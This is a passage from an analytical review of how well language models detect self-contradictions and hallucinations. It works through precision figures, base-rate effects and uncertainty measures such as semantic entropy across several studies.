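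Whether people notice a contradiction also depends on what they are asked to do. The legal annotators saw two statements side by side. In a separate evaluation, reviewers read whole documents for quality and noticed the planted contradiction in only 43% of cases. People can therefore judge a pair of statements consistently and still overlook most contradictions in a long text. This makes test results harder to interpret when a program reports a contradiction that people did not find, because the program may be right.

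### What explaining first does to false contradictions

In the comparison of prompts on Mündler and colleagues' sentence pairs, ChatGPT found many more of the real contradictions when it explained its reasoning before answering Yes or No. It did not report fewer false ones, even though writing out the reasons could have shown that the two sentences were compatible. The last column of the table gives the number of false reports per 1,000 real contradictions in the data, calculated as 1,000 × R × (1 − P)/P, where P is precision and R is the share of real contradictions found.

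| How ChatGPT reached its answer | Precision for contradictions | Real contradictions found | False reports per 1,000 real contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or No immediately | 83.0% | 65.4% | 134 |
| Step by step, in a single reply | 89.0% | 54.2% | 67 |
| Explanation first, then Yes or No | 84.2% | 83.2% | 156 |
| Several explanations, then a majority vote | 86.9% | 77.7% | 117 |

When the model explained before answering, it found 178 more real contradictions than when it answered immediately, but it also reported 22 more false ones. Its precision rose by about one percentage point only because the real ones increased proportionally faster. The step-by-step prompt halved the false reports but missed almost half of the real contradictions. Mündler and colleagues chose the explanation prompt because it gave the best balance, which is reasonable for cleaning up a text. The step-by-step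 prompt might be better for someone who wants each report to be strong evidence of a falsehood.

Changing the judge helped more than changing the prompt. GPT-4 found 82.1% of the contradictions in the same ChatGPT sentences, with a precision of 91.3%. That is about 78 false reports per 1,000 real contradictions, half as many as ChatGPT made as the judge. Llama2-70B-Chat had the highest precision, 95.3%, but found only 45.8% of the contradictions, so its precision came from answering Yes less often rather than from telling the cases apart better.

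Precision also depends on which model wrote the sentences, even when the judge stays the same. With ChatGPT as the judge, precision was 84.2% for ChatGPT's own sentences, 80.1% for GPT-4's and 72.9% for Llama2-70B-Chat's. Mündler and colleagues found that the differences between GPT-4's paired sentences were often subtler and harder to identify.

All these percentages come from comparing the judge with human labels. Since the annotators also counted Ridenhour's two dates and Prince Albert's two reputations as self-contradictions, the share of reports that are strict contradictions must be somewhat lower than the table suggests.

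### False contradictions in whole documents

Mündler and colleagues' judge compares two preselected sentences. Finding a contradiction anywhere in a document is harder. ContraDoc is a collection of documents for testing this. Each contradictory document contains one sentence that conflicts with the rest, such as "Zully never donated her kidney" in a story where she did. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) gives results for two models from 2024, combining several answers from each.

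| Model | Contradictory documents identified | Other documents wrongly called contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77–79% | 28–30% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 59–61% | 33–34% |

GPT-4o reported a contradiction in more than a quarter of the documents that were supposed to have none. It may have been wrong about a much smaller share of the sentence pairs, because one mistake is enough to misclassify a document. If a model compares 100 pairs of sentences and wrongly reports a contradiction in each with probability *f*, independently of the others, it will misclassify the document with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰, which is 29% when *f* is about 0.34%.

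Some of the supposedly consistent documents may also contain contradictions that nobody noticed, since the reviewers in the legal study missed more than half. Such contradictions do occur in carefully edited text. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), by Sina Semnani and colleagues, describes CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for statements that conflict with a given fact. The researchers checked its output by hand and estimated that about 3.3% of the facts in the English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. They present CLAIRE as an assistant that shows possible inconsistencies to a person, which seems right because its reports still need checking.

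Many of the contradictions reported in privacy policies can turn out not to be contradictions when someone checks them. *Privacy Washing* (2026) looks for companies that contradict their own promises about personal data. An NLI program and a filter first select pairs of statements from two collections of policies, then a panel of three language models votes on each pair.

| Collection | Pairs sent to the panel | Confirmed by at least two models | Left after an audit |
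|---|---|---|---|
| OPPT | 293 | 33 | 32 |
| OPP-115 | 663 | 99 | 79 |

The panel rejected about 86% of the pairs. According to *Privacy Washing*, the NLI program tends to flag statements on the same topic that seem opposed but don't conflict. The audit then removed a fifth of the pairs the panel had confirmed in the second collection, because some of the statements described what users can do rather than what the company promises to do. For example, "You can delete your messages" and "We keep messages for 90 days" could both be true if the company keeps a copy of a message after the user removes it from the screen.

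*Privacy Washing* acknowledges that a majority of three models can be wrong, since models from different companies may share the same bias. The author also read all 111 remaining pairs, but one person's reading is a limited check. Some of these pairs may concern different products of one company, in which case both statements can be true.

### What changes when the judge has criteria

Judges may make fewer mistakes if the prompt explains what a contradiction is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested this on privacy policies with a Gemini model and a GPT model. It compared a prompt that only asked for contradictions with one that also gave specific criteria for what counts as a contradiction in a privacy policy.

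| Model | Precision without criteria | Precision with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 17.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT | 9.1% | 26.3% |

Without criteria, one reported contradiction was between a sentence naming WhatsApp Ireland as the provider for users in the European Union and an instruction to send privacy questions to WhatsApp LLC in the United States. These are compatible, because one company can provide the service while another answers privacy questions. The different company names in the policy apparently looked like a conflict about a single fact.

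Criteria clearly helped, especially for the GPT model, but about three out of four reported contradictions were still not real. Policies contain many statements about similar matters and few real contradictions, so finding contradictions in them is much harder than judging a pair of sentences designed to bring out a conflict.

### Recent benchmarks that keep the loose meaning

Some recent benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) use "contradiction" about as loosely as de Marneffe did. Mantravadi and colleagues, for example, planted six types of contradiction in their legal documents.

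| Type | Their example | When both can be true |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | "Applies globally" / "Applies only to APAC" | Never, because of the word "only". |
| Process | "Submit via HR portal" / "Submit through admin" | The company accepts both routes. |
| Policy reversal | "Remote work mandatory" / "Remote work not permitted" | The rules apply to different staff or different dates. |

Their example of specificity is a strict contradiction if both statements are about the same rule, but their description of the type covers any pair in which one statement is "more general or narrow than the other". "Applies globally" and "Applies to APAC" (the Asia-Pacific region) fit that description, yet both can be true because the first entails the second.

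To find contradictions in the finished documents, Mantravadi and colleagues combine an NLI program with GPT-4o. They ask GPT-4o whether both statements can be true at once, which is the right question for the guarantee. But the combined score can override its answer. Each program votes 1 for a contradiction and 0 otherwise, and its vote counts in proportion to its confidence. If *p* is the NLI program's confidence and *q* is GPT-4o's, and only the NLI program sees a contradiction, the score is

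p / (p + q)

which is above the threshold of 0.5 whenever *p* is greater than *q*. So when the two disagree, the more confident one wins. If GPT-4o correctly finds that both statements can be true, with a confidence of 0.8, the NLI program can still turn the pair into a contradiction with a confidence of 0.9. Human annotators check the results afterwards, which limits the damage.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, test judge models on pairs of conversations about a source document. One conversation in each pair contains a single planted flaw, and the judge has to identify the worse conversation, the turn containing the flaw and the type of flaw. *RankJudge* defines a self-contradiction as a later turn contradicting an earlier correct claim "by shifting a qualifier or reframing".

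Changing a qualifier doesn't always produce a contradiction. Suppose an assistant calls rising rents "the primary factor" in a company's losses and later calls them "one of several factors". Both descriptions can be true, because a primary factor is normally one of several. A user might still feel that the assistant has backed down, since the second description is weaker. A change from "the primary factor" to "a minor factor" would be a contradiction. The definition doesn't distinguish these cases, and the fourth premise, that the two predicates exclude each other, can be false.

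Tang and colleagues do have a good reason to include subtle shifts. They want to test whether judges notice that an assistant has become unreliable over a conversation, so they deliberately chose flaws that are hard to spot. They also check that every other claim in both conversations follows from the source document, so they know that only the flawed turn departs from it. A judge that has learned to flag such shifts doesn't have that information in ordinary text, and can't infer from the shift alone that either claim is false.

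The authors read 120 of their 703 usable pairs and found that 17, counting all types of flaw, had an unclear type or didn't match the intended label. That error rate is fairly low, but they checked each pair against their own chosen definition, so a compatible pair would pass if it fit that definition.

### The strict rules in *Beyond Correctness*

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, come much closer to the conditions that the guarantee needs. They study four kinds of defect in answers by models that process both images and text. They call one of these a hard contradiction, and their prompt for the judge gives detailed rules for recognising it. The table compares these rules with the premises of the argument.

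| Premise | Rule in *Beyond Correctness* |
|---|---|
| 1. Definite proposition | Vague wording, rewording and unit conversion don't count by themselves. |
| 2. Same subject | Both claims concern the same object, quantity or conclusion. |
| 3. Same time, context and respect | Both use the same conditions, time and measurement convention. |
| 4. Predicates that exclude each other | The claims cannot both be true. |
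| 5. Assertion without reserve | Neither claim is hedged, withdrawn or offered only as an alternative. |
| 6. Correct judgment | The judge must identify the two conflicting passages. |

This is much better than asking whether two statements "are contradictory". A judge following these rules would have to accept that an object can be on the left from the viewer's side and on the right from its own, which is one of the examples in the prompt. It would also have to accept that "possibly late Shang" is consistent with a remark that an early Western Zhou date cannot be ruled out. The rule about withdrawn claims is suited to checking the final answer.

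Two of the examples of hard contradictions depend on background knowledge. In one, an answer calls a function odd and then calls it even. An odd function satisfies f(−x) = −f(x) and an even function satisfies f(−x) = f(x), so a function that is both must have f(x) = −f(x), which makes it 0 everywhere. The two claims therefore conflict unless the function is f(x) = 0. In the other example, a model derives x = 3, checks it by substitution and then gives x = 5 as the final answer. This is a strict contradiction if the equation has only one solution, but (x − 3)(x − 5) = 0 has both. A reader who can see the exercise will usually know which case applies, but can't learn this from the written rules.

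Wang and colleagues also measured how well judges apply the rules. They collected 2,500 answers, had people label them with the same four categories, and compared the judges' labels with the human ones. These are the results for contradictions.

| Judge | Precision with the image | Precision with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 53.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first | 45.7% | 53.8% |
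| Qwen3.5-27B, answering directly | 33.9% | 36.7% |
| Hy3 | not tested | 48.8% |
| PatternRM, answering directly | not tested | 60.0% |

Wang and colleagues trained PatternRM, a version of Qwen3.5-27B, for this task. It is far more precise than the same model without that training, but two in five of the contradictions it reported were still wrong according to the human labels. Another judge, Hy3, was right 98.7% of the time when it reported that an answer exposed the model's private working, but only 48.8% of the time when it reported a contradiction. Phrases that expose private working, such as "wait, let me reconsider", are easy to recognise, but the judge can only find a contradiction by working out what two passages mean and whether they conflict.

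These figures are not a reliable estimate of the error rate on ordinary text, for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases; about 30% of the answers were ones on which three judges had disagreed. Second, under the rules, a conflict inside exposed working doesn't count as a contradiction, because it belongs to another category. If a judge overlooks this rule, its report is counted as false even if the two passages really conflict. The share of reports that identified real conflicts was therefore probably higher than the table indicates.

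Judges also often disagreed in another part of the project. To train PatternRM, Wang and colleagues had three models label 90,000 answers and kept only those on which all three gave the same verdict in all four categories. That left 52,344 different examples, or 58%. The models must have agreed more often about contradictions alone, since a disagreement in any category excluded an answer. Still, two detectors that relied on different models from this group would often have reached different verdicts.

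### Phantom paradoxes

Ambiguous words and missing context don't explain every false contradiction. Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested models on small logic problems in which everything is defined exactly and a computer can check the answer. In one of his examples, three statements refer to one another:

- A: "B is true."
- B: "C is false."
- C: "A is false and B is true."

The only consistent solution is that A and B are true and C is false. If B is true, then A is true and C is false, which is consistent. If B is false, then A is false and C must be true, but C requires B to be true, so this case fails. The problem can be mistaken for a paradox like the liar sentence because finding out whether A is true requires B, which requires C, which requires A and B again. Bae compares it to the equation x = 2x − 3. Repeatedly replacing x with 2x − 3 never ends, although x = 3 solves the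 equation.

Bae calls it a *phantom paradox* when a model declares such a solvable problem inconsistent. To find the cause, he rewrote each of 56 circular problems in two ways that left the correct answer unchanged. The "grounded" version replaces some references with TRUE or FALSE, so that a reader can work through the statements one after another. The "constraint" version states the same conditions as a list of rules about bits that equal 0 or 1, without mentioning truth. He then asked four open models to label one statement in each problem as true, false, undetermined or inconsistent, and told them in the prompt that "inconsistent" means no assignment satisfies all the conditions.

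| Version of the problem | Correct answers | Wrongly called inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Circular | 32% | about 45% |
| Grounded | 72% | about 14% |
| Constraint | 18% | about 9% |

The models found the constraint version hardest, but they seldom called it inconsistent. Their most common mistake was to call the statement undetermined, so difficulty alone doesn't produce phantom paradoxes. Bae concludes that models treat a circle of references they can't resolve as a sign of contradiction, which is correct for the liar sentence but wrong whenever the circle has a solution.

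He also ruled out some simpler explanations. The effect was just as large when the problems described switches that are on or off, so it didn't depend on the word "true". It also remained when he compared the circular problems with grounded ones that were about equally predictable to each model, so unusual text doesn't explain it either. In a smaller set of ordinary sentences, self-reference that never settles also produced more verdicts of inconsistency than self-reference that settles.

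The size of the effect varied widely between models. Gemma-2-9B wrongly called the circular version inconsistent 57 percentage points more often than the grounded version, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 44 points more often. The difference was about 12 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, though for Llama-3.2-11B it could be due to chance. These models are fairly small or old, and the strongest current ones may solve such short problems easily. Individual answers were also unstable. When Bae ran 256 of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 received the same label, although the average difference between the two versions hardly changed.

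Biographies rarely contain statements about one another's truth, so these percentages can't be applied to Freeman's birth years. But clauses in laws, contracts and company rules do refer to one another, and one clause may apply only if another doesn't. A person or model with the same tendency could call such a set of rules contradictory even though it can be interpreted consistently.

Restating the rules as constraints greatly reduced the number of phantom paradoxes, but the models then missed more real inconsistencies. Of the 36 problems that had no solution, they correctly identified 64% in the circular version and only 16% in the constraint version. Bae therefore recommends passing the restated rules to an external solver, a program that searches the possible assignments systematically. For the three statements above, it has to check only eight assignments.

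## How much precision survives in practice

When ChatGPT reports a contradiction in text it wrote itself, human annotators agree about five times out of six. But someone using the detector to find errors needs to know how often the model has written something false when a contradiction is reported.

### What the 2023 experiments measured

Mündler and colleagues tested models that are long out of date, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They found contradictions in 15.7% to 22.9% of sentences. Precision for contradictions was 72.9% to 84.2% on descriptions with ChatGPT as the judge, and 74.2% to 83.8% on PopQA, a set of short questions. The table gives the four combinations of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on encyclopedia-style text.

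| Generator | Judge | Precision for contradictions | Real contradictions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 84.2% | 83.2% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 80.1% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 88.3% | 65.7% |

These results didn't depend much on how random ChatGPT's output was. Mündler and colleagues generated new descriptions at five randomness settings, from almost none to high, and precision stayed between 79.2% and 84.1%.

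But an earlier version of their paper, with the same 30 topics, gives a precision of 91.0% for ChatGPT judging its own sentences, seven points higher than in the final version. ChatGPT reported 177 contradictions in the earlier version, so chance alone could move the precision by about four points in either direction. It seems safest to treat any of these percentages as accurate only to within five or ten points.

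These figures all measure agreement with annotators about whether two sentences contradict each other, not how often the sentences are false. The annotators also checked separately whether each sentence was factual, which allows a direct test of the guarantee. If they had labelled a pair contradictory and both of its sentences factual, then either at least one of those labels would have been wrong or the pair would not have been a strict contradiction.

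The earlier version reports no such pair. In 133 of ChatGPT's 200 contradictions, both sentences were non-factual, and in the other 67 exactly one was. This agrees with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because the same annotators assigned both kinds of label and discussed them together. Someone who has just decided that two sentences contradict each other is unlikely to mark both as factual. The annotators also marked unsupported sentences as non-factual. If they found a source that placed Ron Ridenhour in Vietnam in 1967 and nothing about 1968, they would have marked one sentence as non-factual even if he was deployed in both years. A better test would give each sentence to a fact-checker who hasn't seen the other one and who can answer "can't tell".

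### From a reported contradiction to a falsehood

Let *q* be the share of flagged pairs that are strict contradictions, and let *b* be the share of the other flagged pairs that contain a false statement anyway. Out of 100 flagged pairs, 100*q* must contain a falsehood, because the guarantee applies to them. The remaining 100(1 − *q*) contain one at the rate *b*. The chance that a flagged pair contains at least one error is therefore

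P(error | flag) = q + (1 − q)b

Nobody has measured *q* or *b* for Mündler and colleagues' detector, so estimating them requires assumptions. The detector's precision is 84.2%, but annotators accepted some pairs that were not strict contradictions, such as the two reputations of Prince Albert. If nine in ten of the accepted pairs were strict, *q* is 0.842 × 0.9, or about 0.758. If three in ten of the other flagged pairs contain a falsehood, *b* is 0.3, and the chance that a flagged pair contains an error is 0.758 + 0.242 × 0.3, or about 83%.

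The next table shows how the answer changes with the generator, the judge and *b* if, as before, nine-tenths of the annotators' contradictions are strict.

| Generator and judge | q | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Chat, judged by ChatGPT | 0.656 | 69% | 76% | 83% |
| ChatGPT, judged by ChatGPT | 0.758 | 78% | 83% | 88% |
| ChatGPT, judged by GPT-4 | 0.822 | 84% | 88% | 91% |

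The chance of an error can't fall below *q*, whatever *b* is. When *q* is high, a poor guess at *b* matters little, because *b* affects only the pairs not counted in *q*.

The 83% error rate among flagged pairs is impressive only if the rate among unflagged pairs is lower. Suppose again that 177 out of 1,000 pairs are contradictory, as in ChatGPT's text. The judge flags about 175 pairs, 147 of them correctly, so it misses 30 contradictions among the 825 unflagged pairs (3.6%). If nine-tenths of these are strict, the share *m* of strict contradictions among the unflagged pairs is about 0.032. With *b* still 0.3, the chance of an error in an unflagged pair is 0.032 + 0.968 × 0.3, or about 32%.

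The difference between flagged and unflagged pairs simplifies to

P(error | flag) − P(error | no flag) = (q − m)(1 − b)

which is 51 percentage points here. It shrinks as *b* grows. If the generator knows so little about a topic that 70% of its consistent pairs contain a falsehood, flagged pairs contain an error 93% of the time and unflagged pairs 71% of the time. The flag is then more often right, but it tells the reader much less, because nearly everything in the text is doubtful. (The calculation assumes that *b* is the same in both groups. It might be higher among flagged pairs if they tend to concern matters on which the generator is unsure.)

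Most errors in unflagged pairs are ones that the generator repeats. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a similar objection to most methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty. These methods measure whether the model's answers agree, not whether they are correct, so they miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

### What happens when contradictions are rare

The 84.2% precision applies to text in which contradictions are common. When they are rare, a judge that is just as good at telling contradictory pairs from compatible ones has much lower precision, because there are more compatible pairs it could wrongly flag for each contradictory one.

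In the example above, ChatGPT wrongly flags about 28 of the 823 compatible pairs, or 3.4%. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a flagged pair is a real contradiction:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (83.2% / 3.4%)

A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a pair is contradictory by about 25. If one pair in 100 is contradictory, a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to about 25:99, so the precision is about 20%.

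| Share of pairs that are contradictory | Precision, ChatGPT as judge | Precision, GPT-4 as judge | Precision, ChatGPT in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.7% | 84% | 91% | 93% |
| 1% | 20% | 33% | 38% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 5.7% |

This is only an illustration, because the 17.7% is the share of sentences with at least one contradiction, and some sentences have several pairs. The last column doesn't have this problem because the earlier version counts pairs. Of the 1,201 compatible pairs it lists, ChatGPT wrongly flagged about 16, or 1.3%. This is much lower than 3.4%, but precision still falls sharply when contradictions are rare.

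Contradictions are rare when a program compares every claim in a long text with every other. A text with 100 claims has 4,950 pairs. If five of them are contradictory, ChatGPT would find about four and wrongly report about 166 compatible pairs. To keep a precision of 84%, it could wrongly report only about one compatible pair in 6,400.

In a real text it would probably do better than this, because most of the 4,950 pairs concern unrelated matters, which no competent judge would mistake for contradictions. The 3.4% comes from harder pairs, which share a subject and relation. But low precision does occur in practice. Only 1.2% of the apparent contradictions that Ritter and colleagues took from the web were genuine, and Gemini's precision on the hard pairs in RefNLI was 36.8%.

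A smaller effect of the same kind probably occurred in Mündler and colleagues' own work. They ran the detector on 100 more topics without human labels, and ChatGPT flagged contradictions in 12.7% of the sentences. If its rates of correct and false flags were the same as before, about 11.7% of the sentences actually contained a contradiction, and precision was about 77% instead of 84%.

The problem also affects the simpler method of asking a model outright whether a sentence is false. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested this method on 26,803 true sentences and as many false ones. The model paraphrased a true sentence from a dataset, then made a false version by changing one key phrase, for example turning a musician from Scotland into one from Ireland. The same model later judged whether each sentence contained misinformation.

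When GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned before answering, it found 58.2% of the false sentences with a precision of 83.8%, similar to that of the contradiction detector. Half of the test sentences were false, so these figures imply that it also labeled about 11% of the true sentences as false. If only one sentence in ten were false, its precision would be about 36%.

The false sentences were also unlike most hallucinations, because the model had made them by altering a statement it had been given as true. Kadotani and colleagues argue that such sentences reproduce real hallucinations. When they hid the changed phrase and had the model fill the gap, it produced the same false phrase in 3.17% of cases, compared with 0.775% by chance. That is some evidence for their claim, but the model gave a different answer in nearly 97% of cases.

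ChatGPT did far worse on its own natural errors. In the earlier version of their paper, Mündler and colleagues had it classify single sentences from its descriptions as factual or not. It scored 14.2% on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found, compared with 85.4% for detecting contradictions. The comparison isn't exact, since the two tasks have different right answers, but it supports their reason for comparing pairs, which is that a model can detect that two birth years differ even when it can't identify whether a birth year is correct.

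### From the pair to a single sentence

A reader normally sees only the original sentence. Both sentences were non-factual in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. If the original is the false one in half of the remaining 36.9%, it is false in

0.631 + 0.369 / 2 ≈ 82%

of all the contradictions. The even split is an assumption. If the original were true in all the remaining cases, the figure would be 63.1%, and if it were false in all of them, 100%.

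The 63.1% may be too high, because nothing online settled the disputed detail in 35.2% of the contradictions. If the annotators marked both sentences as non-factual in all of these cases, but one of the two was actually true each time, then both sentences were false in only 27.9% of the contradictions. If the original is the false sentence in half of the rest, the chance that it is false is 0.279 + 0.721 / 2, or about 64%.

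Flagged pairs also include some that are not strict contradictions. With the earlier values of *q* and *b*, and assuming that errors in the two sentences of those pairs are independent, the original sentence is false in 52% to 66% of flagged pairs. At least one of the two sentences is false in 83%. A detector that highlights the original sentence as an error would therefore be wrong much more often than one that reports an error somewhere in the pair.

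*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests whether disagreement between two copies of a small model, one of which stores its internal numbers less precisely, can predict when the copy in use is wrong. The best measure of disagreement scored 0.684, only 0.001 more than entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers and doesn't need a second copy. Comparing the model's answers to the same question with the options in a different order worked better but took somewhat more computation. If two copies choose different answers and only one option is correct, at least one copy is wrong, but it may not be the one in use.

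### Whether removing the conflict makes the text more accurate

Deleting the disputed information can fail to reduce falsehood in the text a reader sees, as the *Black Mirror* example showed, although Mündler and colleagues claim that it always does. Assuming an even split, the original sentence is true in about 18% of ChatGPT's contradictions, so the deletion removes no falsehood in those cases.

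It even raises the share of the text that is false. Suppose a description contains ten details, three of them false. Deleting a false detail lowers the share of falsehoods from 30% to 22%, and deleting a true one raises it to 33%. In general, if *F* out of *N* details are false and the deleted detail is false with probability *f*, the expected share afterwards is

(F − f) / (N − 1)

This is lower than *F*/*N* exactly when *f* is greater than *F*/*N*. The revision therefore helps on average if the details it deletes are false more often than the details in the text as a whole. With *f* between 52% and 66%, that holds for any text in which less than half of the details are false. The claim should be that the revision usually makes a text more accurate, and there is a good case for that.

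Mündler and colleagues report that the revision removed 89.5% of the contradictions and kept 100.8% of the informative facts. They measured informativeness by counting pairs of sentences that don't contradict each other, without checking whether the sentences were true or how much detail they contained. The second figure therefore suggests that the revision keeps most of the text, but it may still have removed true details. Dropping every sentence with a reported contradiction removed 94.8% of the contradictions but kept only 89.4% of the facts by the same measure.

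In a 2024 conference talk, Mündler and colleagues used a description of the Canadian historian Thomas Chapais. ChatGPT first gave his birthplace as Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu and then as Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie, both in Quebec. The revised text says only that he was born in Quebec. The revision removes the error, but it also removes the correct birthplace, Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie.

The original also placed Chapais in the Senate of Canada from 1908 to 1920. He was a senator, but not in those years, and the revision removes his membership along with the dates. It also keeps the false claim that his *Cours d'histoire du Canada* has two volumes, when it has eight. A false detail survives if ChatGPT repeats it or if the pipeline never checks it.

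### Disagreement when several answers are right

Many detectors don't look for contradictions at all. They put the same question to a model several times and treat variation among the answers as a sign of error. One common measure, *semantic entropy*, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives an answer from group *i*. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and rises as its answers spread over more groups.

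*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) explains why this works for questions with one right answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, the right one gets at most a quarter, so at least three-quarters of the model's answers are wrong. High entropy therefore guarantees a high error rate, but a model with low entropy may still be putting nearly all its probability on a wrong answer. The paper can show only that this is unlikely for a model that is accurate on average and often confident. Likewise, a contradiction guarantees that one of the statements is false, but statements that agree may all be false.

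The reasoning fails when a question has several right answers. One of their examples asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, the three things that a fire needs. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. Tomov and colleagues estimated how often each answer should occur from how often Wikipedia mentions it in this connection, which gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would give two different answers to two requests with probability

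1 − (0.35² + 0.36² + 0.29²) ≈ 66%

without ever being wrong. "Heat is a component" and "Oxygen is a component" don't exclude each other, so a careful judge would find no contradiction. A measure that only counts different answers can't make that distinction. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the model's answer probabilities can do so in general, because the same probabilities may be a perfect match for the truth in one case and far from it in another.

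The experiment tested several measures on six models, using ordinary trivia questions and two sets of questions with more than one right answer. Each score below is the chance that, of two questions, the model is further from the truth on the one with higher semantic entropy. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Scores for semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, one right answer | 0.73 to 0.91 |
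| AmbigQA*, often several right answers | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| MAQA*, often several right answers | 0.52 to 0.59 |

Disagreement among three different language models did no better, scoring at least 0.85 on TriviaQA but at most 0.51 on MAQA*. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures scored below 0.5, meaning that more variation tended to accompany a better match to the truth.

But Tomov and colleagues measure error by comparing the model's probabilities with the estimated frequencies of the right answers, not by counting false answers. A model that always answered "heat" would score very badly because it gives no probability to fuel or oxygen, even though all its answers would be true. Their results show that variation doesn't reveal how well a model has learned the range of correct answers, but it could still help predict whether a particular answer is false.

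In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and one leaves out something essential, so nobody can answer it without asking what it refers to. They put the questions to five models, including GPT-4.1, and used GPT-5 to mark each answer correct or incorrect, accepting any right answer where there were several.

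The score measures how much the average quality of the answers improves as a system discards the ones that look least certain. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The scores reported here are averages over the five models.

| Measure of uncertainty | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
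| Agreement among answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

When a question has several right answers, semantic entropy loses about a quarter of its value but remains much better than chance, so variation among answers is still some evidence of falsehood. This may be partly because a model that knows none of the right answers gives varying wrong ones. Asking the model how confident it is worked very well on questions with one right answer but worst of all on those with several.

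The results for underspecified questions are harder to relate to falsehood because Goloburda and colleagues counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification. An answer that was true on one reasonable reading therefore counted as a failure. They report that underspecified questions and questions with several right answers cause opposite kinds of failure. When a question has several right answers, a model's correct answers vary and look uncertain. The opposite failure, for an underspecified question, would be a model that gives the same answer each time, based on one reading. Its answers would look certain, and a contradiction detector would detect nothing.
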